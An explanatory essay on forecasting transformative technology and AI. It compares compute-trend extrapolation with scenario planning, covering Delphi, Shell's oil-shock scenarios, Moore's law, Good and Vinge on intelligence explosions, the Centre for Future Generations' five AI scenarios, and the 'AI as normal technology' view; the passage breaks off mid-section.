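# Forecasting transformative technology: social scenarios and compute-driven extrapolation

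## What long-term technology forecasts are and how the two traditions began

Long-term technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines will be able to do decades from now and what people will do with them. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Gordon and Helmer (1964) took "long-range" to mean roughly ten to fifty years. They argued that governments planning schools, cities, weapons and space programmes that far ahead already relied on guesses, so it seemed better to collect those guesses systematically.

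Two forecasters asked what artificial intelligence will be like in 2040 may agree on every fact about the present and still give answers that have little in common. One plots the computing power that developers have used to train each leading AI system, extends the line to 2040, and asks what a system trained with that much could do. She expects the technology to determine how quickly things change and society to adjust. Her colleague asks who will have adopted AI by then, what legislatures will have allowed, and which professions will have resisted it, because he expects institutions and choices to decide how much the technology matters, and perhaps how fast it improves.

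The two traditions overlap in practice. Scenario writers often use trends. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, a history of futures research in the United States, recall *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned of decline within a century if growth in population, industry and pollution continued unchanged. Forecasters who start from computing trends also write stories, such as *AI 2027*, a narrative of the near future with dated events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, advise officials to treat even numerical AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for the plausible and serious ones without waiting for agreement on the odds.

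### Kinds of forecast, and the arithmetic of growth

A *point forecast* is a single date or number, such as "AGI in 2035". A *probability distribution* spreads the forecaster's belief over many dates. Someone might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2070, with the remaining 20 per cent covering later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50 per cent, in this case 2040. Quoting only the median reduces the distribution to a point forecast and hides how unsure the forecaster was.

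*Extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. A *scenario* describes one possible future, usually as part of a set and without a probability. Nobody can mark a scenario right or wrong as they can a predicted date, because its author never claimed it would happen.

Trend forecasters of AI mostly extrapolate *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. They count training compute in *FLOP*, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation by a computer. (FLOPS, or FLOP per second, is a speed.)

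Compute has tended to grow *exponentially*, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The *doubling time* is how long one doubling takes. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every d years reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after t years. For example, if a hypothetical training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP and compute doubles every six months, there are ten doublings in five years. That is a 1,024-fold increase, or about three *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten), so a run at the end of the period uses about 10²⁷ FLOP. If the doubling time is twelve months instead, compute grows only 32-fold in the same five years. After ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about a thousand, so a modest error in the measured rate becomes a very large error in the forecast.

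### What the forecasts are about

The level the curve has to reach is harder to define. Sarma and colleagues use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effect on society, which must be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Modellers often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive work. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI does AI research and so produces AI that is better at that research. Current systems already help their developers with code and experiments, but Sarma and colleagues are concerned with the point at which AI automates all or nearly all of the research process.

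The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND review discusses, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Some of those 69 years may reflect a real difference, because Sarma and colleagues read the labour question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the gap among the survey's framing effects. Their own text is a small warning here. In one place they gloss high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Those are not the same machine. (Language models drafted most of the review, as it openly states, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

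A lot of confusion remains even with the target fixed, because forecasters run together three stages that Sarma and colleagues separate:

- A capability exists. Some AI system can do the thing for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- Organisations deploy it. The capability is part of widely used products or workflows, but broad social effects have not yet appeared.
- Society changes. AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

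Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when the economy will change. So a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. For example, a developer could build a system in late 2030 that meets the definition of AGI, but keep it in-house for a couple of years for legal and security reasons. Banks and hospitals might then buy access, but keep their existing staff and procedures while they settle who is liable for mistakes and rebuild their work around the system. Employment statistics might not start to change until the mid-2040s.

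A gap of fifteen years would be short by some historical standards. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI has to follow this pattern. Software can spread through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. The distinction therefore reconciles the researcher and the economist only if both accept a long gap. A researcher who expects recursive self-improvement to begin in 2030 probably does not, and in that case clarifying definitions would not resolve their disagreement. Some effects can also come before wide adoption, since a system with dangerous skills in cyberattack or biology can matter for security while its developer is still the only user.

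### RAND, Delphi and the scenario

The older tradition grew up around RAND, which the US Air Force created after the Second World War. Military planners needed some view of what an enemy could do decades later because the weapons they were considering took so long to develop.

One tool that came out of this was the *Delphi* technique, a way of pooling expert opinion that a later RAND critique traces to the late 1940s. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, explained that when experts meet around a table, the loudest or most senior person sways the others, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. In a Delphi study the experts answer separately, usually by questionnaire. The organisers send back the median answer and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. Anyone whose answer is outside that range must either revise it or give a reason. The organisers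 then send everyone the reasons, and later the objections to them, and take the median of the fourth round as the nearest thing to a consensus. In Helmer's example, experts estimated the year in which a machine would understand the questions in a standard IQ test and score above 150. The final median was 1990, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2000.

That question came from the 1964 study, in which Gordon and Helmer collected answers from 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They distinguished "forecasting", or mapping out possible futures, from "predicting" a single one. Two of their panels faced the dispute between trends and choices. The population panel forecast considerably slower growth than extrapolating the historical curve would have. Its members' reasons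 concerned medical progress, food supply and the acceptance of birth control, and the spread of their answers suggests they found acceptance the hardest to predict. On the automation panel, nearly everyone thought unemployment would be a very serious problem. A third of the panel expected social upheaval, but the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. The panel rated ten countermeasures, placing new kinds of employment and retraining near the top and laws to shield household and service jobs from automation last.

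Helmer concluded from this sort of work that many futures were possible and none inevitable, and that planners could estimate their probabilities and to some extent change them. Many later scenario writers stopped using probabilities.

The *scenario* came from Herman Kahn, another member of RAND's early staff, who used it to confront military planners with the possible outcomes of their decisions about thermonuclear war. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded after leaving RAND, defines scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business in the late 1960s. Other RAND staff left to start the Institute for the Future and the Futures Group, and by the mid-1970s Congress had its own futures researchers. Rejeski and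 Olson date the field's American peak to about 1980. The field then lost much of its public support, partly because of failed prophecies and partly because the Reagan administration saw little value in long-range government planning.

### Moore, Good and Vinge

The trend tradition arguably began with a four-page magazine article of April 1965, seven months after Gordon and Helmer's report. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. He explained that adding components makes each one cheaper until falling yields (fewer working chips from each batch) push the cost per component up again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw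 no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975. His figures are approximate, since ten exact doublings of 50 make 51,200.

Moore's law was thus at first a claim about manufacturing costs, not about the speed of computers or the largest chip anyone could build. Moore supported the extrapolation by arguing that the components would fit on existing wafers, that the heat was manageable, and that no physical barrier prevented better yields. He also predicted home computers and portable communications equipment but gave no dates. Ten years later he slowed the expected rate to one doubling every two years, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the projection. People still disagree about whether the curve reflects the technology itself or the coordinated efforts of the firms that relied on it.

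The statistician I. J. Good wrote about thinking machines, which Moore's article had not discussed, at almost the same time. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966; later writers date the essay to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

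The idea was not entirely new. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) finds a version of it in Good's own 1959 work and a related warning from Alan Turing in 1951. The step from "can design a better machine" to "explosion" requires each round of improvement to come quickly and make the next one no harder, and the short argument gives no reason why it should.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined the hardware curve with Good's intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was addressing a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was improving steadily. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and gave these dates because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years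 predicting it within thirty years. He expected the intelligence explosion to follow, and called this the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future no longer apply.

Vinge acknowledged that the step from computing power to intelligence was the weak point in his forecast. He described a 1992 workshop where some participants put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain. The majority agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. Moravec, like Ray Kurzweil after him, based his forecasts on hardware trends. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, and that computers could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubles every two years, three orders of magnitude take about 20 years and ten take about 66. Computers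 would then match the brain in 2012 or in 2058, depending on how much a neuron computes, which hardware trends don't measure. Vinge also described what was effectively a scenario in which he was wrong. Engineers fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s, and the world is left with very powerful computers but no runaway.

Vinge and Helmer disagreed about how much people could do to influence the outcome. Helmer believed that planning could shift the odds between futures. Vinge thought that every advance in automation brought such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or artistic, that a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He accepted that people could still influence the starting conditions, though it might not be clear which way to push. His view is close to *technological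 determinism*, the view that technology follows its own course and society adjusts to it, except that in his account human rivalry drives the technology forward.

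## Scenario planning: preparing for several futures shaped by choices

*Scenario planning* is the practice of building several contrasting scenarios and testing plans against all of them. Its defenders share Helmer's belief that people can change how likely different futures are. If the state of the world in 2040 depends on laws that nobody has drafted and investments that nobody has approved, it can't be predicted from data about the present, however much we have. A planner can still describe a handful of futures that those decisions might lead to and ask which plans would work in each. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the field's techniques, argues similarly that people who don't think creatively about the future risk a nasty surprise, and that because the future is uncertain, they should prepare for several plausible versions of it, including ones they don't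 expect.

The French school of *la prospective* gave choice the largest role. Gaston Berger, who founded its research centre, wrote normative scenarios, which describe a future worth aiming at, to guide public policy. Bertrand de Jouvenel argued in *The Art of Conjecture* (1964) that there are facts only about the past. He thought people could form opinions about the future but could not know it, because it is still open to human will.

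Herman Kahn was less interested in desirable futures. He wrote scenarios as though someone in the future were describing them. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener began with a "surprise-free" projection, which continued the trends they considered best established, and then varied it to produce worlds that were more integrated, more inward-looking or more disorderly. Early scenario planning therefore used trends, as the basis for one future among several. The book also listed a hundred likely technical innovations, which later researchers scored.

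Planners often compare scenarios to wind tunnels (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013, *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*). They test a strategy in each scenario to see whether it survives, looking for a *robust* strategy that does acceptably in all of them. For example, a port might choose between a deep-water berth that pays off only if trade keeps growing and a road link that is useful either way. A planner who expects growth may prefer the berth, but a serious possibility of a slump is a reason to build the road.

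### Shell before the oil shock

The method owes most of its reputation to Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack and Edward Newland developed it. Wack had been head of planning at Shell's French company (Harvard Business Review, 2013). In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate, so managers learn to rely on them. But forecasters generally assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts miss the big shifts, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

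Shell's first four scenarios, which its planners wrote in 1971, were not much use either. One was surprise-free. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, the world economy grew at half the expected rate, or coal and nuclear power displaced oil. Senior managers found nothing in them to act on. Wack did not think they were afraid of uncertainty, because they routinely decided whether to risk millions on drilling in Brazil or the North Sea. They could use geological theory to reason about drilling, but the scenarios contained raw uncertainties and no way to judge between them.

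The planners then looked for what Wack called *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, if very heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days after that. For oil, the predetermined element was the producers' self-interest. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so it would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would earn more than it could usefully spend. No country had both ample reserves and the capacity to absorb the revenue, so none had a strong motive to pump as much as the consuming countries' plans required.

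In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. The A scenarios assumed an oil supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, and differed in how consuming countries would respond. The B scenarios described what would have to be true to avoid a disruption. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required exploration to succeed almost everywhere at once, producers to be willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 per cent for each oil province. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of any three provinces would be under 3 per cent.

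Managers were impressed, but Wack found that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres changed what they were doing. He concluded that a planner's job was to change how managers saw the world, and that accurate documents alone would not do this. In the 1973 scenarios, written before that October's oil embargo, the planners treated a disruption as certain but left open when it would come, how high prices would go and how governments would react. They told refiners and marketers to prepare for a low-growth industry. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the shock by five and fifteen years, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

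Shell's 1973 scenarios are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Harvard Business Review* that Shell-style scenario planning was never really about prediction. Wack wrote that the planners knew the disruption would happen, which is a forecast, and a good one, although a year earlier they had put the date two years too late. The B family of scenarios mattered because it showed managers how much they would have to believe to reject that forecast. The case therefore supports using scenarios to persuade more clearly than it supports declining to predict. It is also Wack's own account of his work, written twelve years later, and he says that the embargo itself convinced any managers who still had doubts.

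### Three ways to build a set

Shell's French company had tried the simplest method, the *two-axis matrix*, in 1970. Planners list the forces that could affect their decision, pick two that are both important and uncertain, and define two contrasting outcomes for each. The combinations form four boxes, and the planners write a story for each and test their plans against it. Wack's team chose the supply of natural gas, which could be large or small, and France's oil policy, which could go on favouring national companies or become more liberal under European pressure. Wack found the result disappointing because the four boxes gave obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. The exercise did help the team see how the uncertainties interacted, which led them to look for the predetermined elements.

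Considering two uncertainties together can change which outcome is preferable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario methods to AI risk, gives an example that combines three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. A planner who considers each uncertainty separately might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and easy safety to hard safety. But if safety is easy, AGI might be so beneficial that having it sooner would be better.

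Delphi surveys, which collect separate answers from experts over repeated rounds, can also supply material for scenarios. A forecaster wants the final median, but a scenario writer may learn more from disagreement that remains after the last round. Suppose eight experts estimate when driverless lorries will carry most long-distance freight. Four say 2032, and four say 2062 because they expect unions and insurers to resist. The median is 2047, a date none of them gave. Their reasons are more useful to the writer because they show that the two groups differ over resistance from unions and insurers. The writer can make that resistance an axis and describe one future where it is strong and another where it is weak.

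*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, handles more uncertainties than a grid can:

1. The analysts choose the parameters, the features of the world that could turn out differently.
2. They list the possible values of each one.
3. They form every combination that takes one value from each parameter.
4. They go through the values in pairs, mark the pairs that cannot occur together, and delete every combination that contains such a pair.
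5. They group the survivors and write a story for each group.

Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Nobody could read them all, so the analysts instead judge which pairs of values are compatible. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 judgements. If the analysts decide that "strict international limits on training" cannot go with "open military race", they remove every combination containing both, which is one in 25, or 390,625. If they rule out five of the 25 value pairs for every pair of parameters, and the exclusions fall at random, a given combination survives with probability 0.8⁴⁵, and only about 425 are left. Real exclusions cluster, so the actual number would differ.

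This speed is also a weakness, since a few mistaken judgements about what cannot happen can remove hundreds of thousands of futures unexamined. Convergence Analysis describes an AI study in which Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about 14 parameters, then used a computer to reduce the 15,116,544 possible combinations to four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. The technique organises opinion without adding evidence, so, as Convergence Analysis notes, the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts.

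### Five scenarios for AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, applied morphological analysis to advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025 and published the result in July 2025. It started with 25 parameters that could change important policy decisions, kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and defined each as a yes-or-no question. "Automated AI R&D" is a yes if AI agents can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold. "Powerful open-weight models" is a yes if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. "Multilateral AI safety agreement" is a yes if at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding limits on development. The other six concern useful agents, guardrails against misuse, reliable methods of aligning AI with its developers' goals, how far the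 United States leads China, whether one developer is well ahead of the rest, and whether the American and Chinese governments are racing each other.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. CFG describes four kinds of combination that it excluded. It dropped futures where the two governments race without automated AI R&D, because it thought AI would not become a big enough national security priority. It dropped futures with neither automated R&D nor a solution to alignment, because alignment matters less when AI is less capable. It considered a clear front-runner incompatible with a narrow American lead unless there was an international agreement. It also left out futures where powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse. CFG accepted that these were plausible, but thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number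 of scenarios manageable.

Those four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team narrowed these to about ten by discussing which clusters were "must-haves" for policymakers, so the selection depended mostly on judgement. Some of the exclusions are also debatable. Governments might well race because they *expect* automated research, before anyone has achieved it. The set also leaves out futures where releasing open-weight models goes well, so a reader who used it to decide whether to restrict them would get a skewed answer.

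CFG also consulted twenty experts, in a process it describes as inspired by Delphi. They came from academia, civil society and government, had no direct industry affiliations, and included people from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, and from Epoch AI, which tracks training compute. Their feedback changed the set of scenarios. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but added a second ending with a long standoff after experts objected. Delphi relies on experts answering separately, and much of that was lost because these experts commented on drafts and debated them in online discussions.

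The published set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG also gave each scenario its own growth rate for the compute used in the largest training run, together with a factor by which that growth slows:

| Scenario | What happens | Initial yearly growth in compute | Slowing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful, narrow applications | 2.5× | 0.7 |
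| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable agents and consolidate their control | 3× | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | A major incident sharply slows training | 3.25× | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | 3.25× | 0.875 |
| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | 3.5× | 0.9 |

If the slowing factor multiplies the growth rate each year, the largest run after three years is about five times its starting size in Plateau and about 31 times in Take-off. A forecaster who extrapolates compute would try to measure that growth rate and derive the future from it, whereas CFG wrote the story first and chose a rate to fit. In Diplomacy, training slows because people respond to an incident. The scenario illustrates a slowdown in compute growth but gives no evidence that such a response would cause one.

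Not every turning point in the set is a choice. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and by 2029 most people think of AI as an ordinary tool. In the other, the run works, and within months a rival releases a similar model whose weights anyone can download. A research collective strips out the model's safeguards, automated hacking spreads, and governments hastily ban the publication of large models. People make decisions in both endings, but which ending occurs depends on whether the training run works, a technical question of the kind trend forecasters try to answer.

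CFG's original 25 parameters included "quick AI uptake", meaning more than a billion weekly users. CFG dropped it as "downstream", because the number of users seemed to depend mostly on what AI could do, who was developing it and how fiercely they competed. It dropped job losses for a similar reason. The project's method belongs to the social tradition, so it is surprising that it largely agreed with the trend forecasters that capability drives adoption.

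### Vinge's scenarios

People who expect rapid change can still use scenario planning. Vernor Vinge (2005) still thought the Singularity was the most likely future short of catastrophe when he told a conference of computing professionals not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He recommended a variety of credible scenarios instead, and based three of his four on what might happen to Moore's law.

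In the first scenario, exponential growth in hardware ends in collapse. So many ordinary objects now depend on similar semiconductor parts that a single threat, such as an electromagnetic pulse attack, could disable most of them at once. In the second, growth levels off, perhaps because programmers cannot manage any more complexity, and software work becomes digging through old code. In the third, growth continues long enough to produce the Singularity, which might take a few hours or several years to unfold. The fourth depends on the same technology as the others but is about what people in power do with it. It assumes only a few more years of hardware progress, which governments use for pervasive law enforcement.

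Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how the trend could fail without any physical obstacle. In this scenario, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers see no reason to buy faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and research that needs better computers stagnates too. Because the mechanism is economic, a forecaster could be right about the physics of chips and still get the trend wrong.

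He then sketched three longer futures for a world without a Singularity: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and repeated cycles of disaster and recovery. He thought the cycles much more plausible than the golden age. Although he had a strong view about which future was coming, he used the exercise to look for robust plans. He argued for settlements beyond Earth and research into longer lifespans, which he thought would help in most of these futures.

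Vinge told his 2005 audience to watch for symptoms of each scenario. He admitted that scenario planning does not cover every surprise, but hoped it would give people more flexibility than relying on one vision of the future.

### What scenarios do to people's judgement

It is hard to test whether scenario planning improves decisions. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it by 1981. It also reports that an extensive literature search found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all of them with students. A field study had linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but stronger firms may be more likely to use it.

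Two of the three experiments, both small, tested the common claim that scenarios cure overconfidence, and they got opposite results. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students estimate quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, with a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, the students were less confident and widened their ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the world's population or the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead. Students who used scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the designs, since Schoemaker had no control group, or from how familiar the students were with the questions.

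The third experiment was more favourable. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have spent an afternoon on a thoughtful exercise may well feel they decided better.

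Phadnis and colleagues ran studies with people who make such decisions. American transport agencies invited executives, planners and academics to assess roads, railways, ports and other investments for the next thirty years. Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. They then spent a morning on one scenario, saw how other groups had judged the same investments under different scenarios, and answered again. In the first study, 189 of 343 judgements changed in recommendation, confidence or both, as did 198 of 285 in the second. Average confidence hardly changed, going from 0.811 to 0.814 in the second study.

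The researchers found that experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked on, and less favourable if it was not. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of investing, as advocates of the method would hope. The first result is more worrying, because it means that whoever writes the scenarios can influence the decision, and one vivid story may steer people more than it broadens their thinking. There was no control group, so some of the changes may have come from a day's discussion with other experts.

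*Strategic persistence*, the habit of sticking with a strategy that used to work, is closer to the problem Wack faced at Shell. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports that imagining several futures helped players change strategy in a business simulation game they could win only by doing so. It helped by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, and the effect depended on how well they had been doing before.

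The most awkward evidence for advocates of scenario planning comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the book's scenario experiments, experts who imagined more branches of the future gave probabilities that summed to more than 1, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. The main study, which ran for almost twenty years, prevented this inconsistency by having experts rate three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10 so that the ratings added up to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

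Imagining detailed scenarios can inflate probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives a country an 80 per cent chance of staying united and a 20 per cent chance of breaking up. She is then asked to imagine a break-up through a referendum, a financial crisis or a disputed election. She finds each story believable and gives them 15, 15 and 10 per cent. Her probability of a break-up is now 40 per cent, but nothing has prompted her to lower the 80, so her total is 120 per cent. The detail makes each story seem more likely, although adding detail can never raise a story's probability.

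Scenario planning counters one bias, the neglect of alternatives, but can create another by making every alternative seem too likely. A partial remedy is to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 per cent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a forecasting project that taught some participants to do this as part of their training in scenario development. The training took under an hour a year and also covered identifying drivers and considering best and worst cases. Planners who refuse to give probabilities can't apply this check.

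### The dispute over probabilities

Trend forecasters' main objection to scenario planning is that planners refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. If a planner describes a plateau, an arms race and a takeoff without giving any of them a probability, almost anything that happens will resemble one of the three. Since she cannot be wrong, nobody can judge her skill, and she has no errors to learn from.

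Many planners reply that this judges scenarios by the wrong standard. Wack wanted managers to revise their picture of the world. Whether they do can be checked, and he found that two thirds of Shell's decision centres had not. CFG decided against assigning likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than which was most probable. Probabilities may also give a false impression of precision. Convergence Analysis points out that AI experts disagree widely, that their answers change with the wording of the question, and that in one tournament on AI progress the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance.

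These are good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but planners still have to decide which futures deserve attention and money. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a measure that would prevent $200 million of damage in one scenario and do nothing in the others. On average, the measure pays for itself only if that scenario has more than a 5 per cent chance. Even if the government never states a probability, it acts as though it has judged whether the chance is above 5 per cent when it decides whether to buy the measure. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone eventually has to decide which group is more likely. CFG declines to assign likelihoods, but one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Shell's planners used their own staff's estimate of 30 per cent to discredit the three-miracles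 scenario.

Sarma and colleagues want officials to prepare without waiting for agreement on the odds, and they propose using forecasts to help structure the scenarios. A ministry can learn from a forecast with a wide range that it needs one plan for AGI arriving in three years and another for AGI arriving in thirty. They add that planning for the harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones, though they draw this from experience rather than measurement.

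Officials have made so little use of forecasts because a minister who is told that an event has a 20 per cent chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would move under a different investment policy or diplomatic strategy. Such forecasts take up the planners' concern with choices and restore probabilities to scenarios. The approach is demanding, though, because only one of the policies will happen, so nobody can directly score the forecasts for the others.

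They also recommend that officials decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would force them to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is a long way off. Attaching signs like these to each scenario makes the scenarios easier to test, because it commits planners to claims that could turn out to be wrong.

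## The view that institutions and adoption set the pace

CFG left the number of AI users out of its scenarios because it thought uptake would follow from AI's capabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes nearly the opposite claim. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations need that long to learn to use a powerful new technology, and more capable models do little to speed up that process.

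When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that institutions will shape its effects as they shaped those of earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will fail to have much effect, as some readers have thought. They reject technological determinism, and their thesis is partly a recommendation: if AI's effects depend on how people deploy it, people should concentrate on deployment.

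### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from capability to social change more finely than Sarma and colleagues do. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies use them to build applications. Individuals and firms decide whether to adopt the applications, and finally organisations, habits and laws adapt to them. This last, wider process is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan illustrated the steps with programming. The language model is the method, and a code editor built on it is the application. People who use the editor to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters, and widespread use of highly personalised software would be the adaptation.

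Applying a method takes longer when errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can handle harder roads, which supply better data for improving the cars further. But developers could not let unsafe cars learn by crashing, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty wherever mistakes matter and simulation is poor. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even in each firm.

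High test scores can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and competent lawyers disagree about what makes a good one. Benchmarks are therefore hardest to build for the work whose automation would change the profession most.

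Adoption takes time even when the product is cheap and works. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and nearly all of them may ignore it. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes their account of how quickly AI is spreading.

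Adoption, the last step, is usually the slowest, particularly where safety is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons for this caution. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from diagnoses that doctors had already made.

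### Why faster research might not matter much

Most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are outside the AI system, so they would disagree with a trend forecaster who accepted that these delays exist but expected AI to improve so quickly that they soon become irrelevant.

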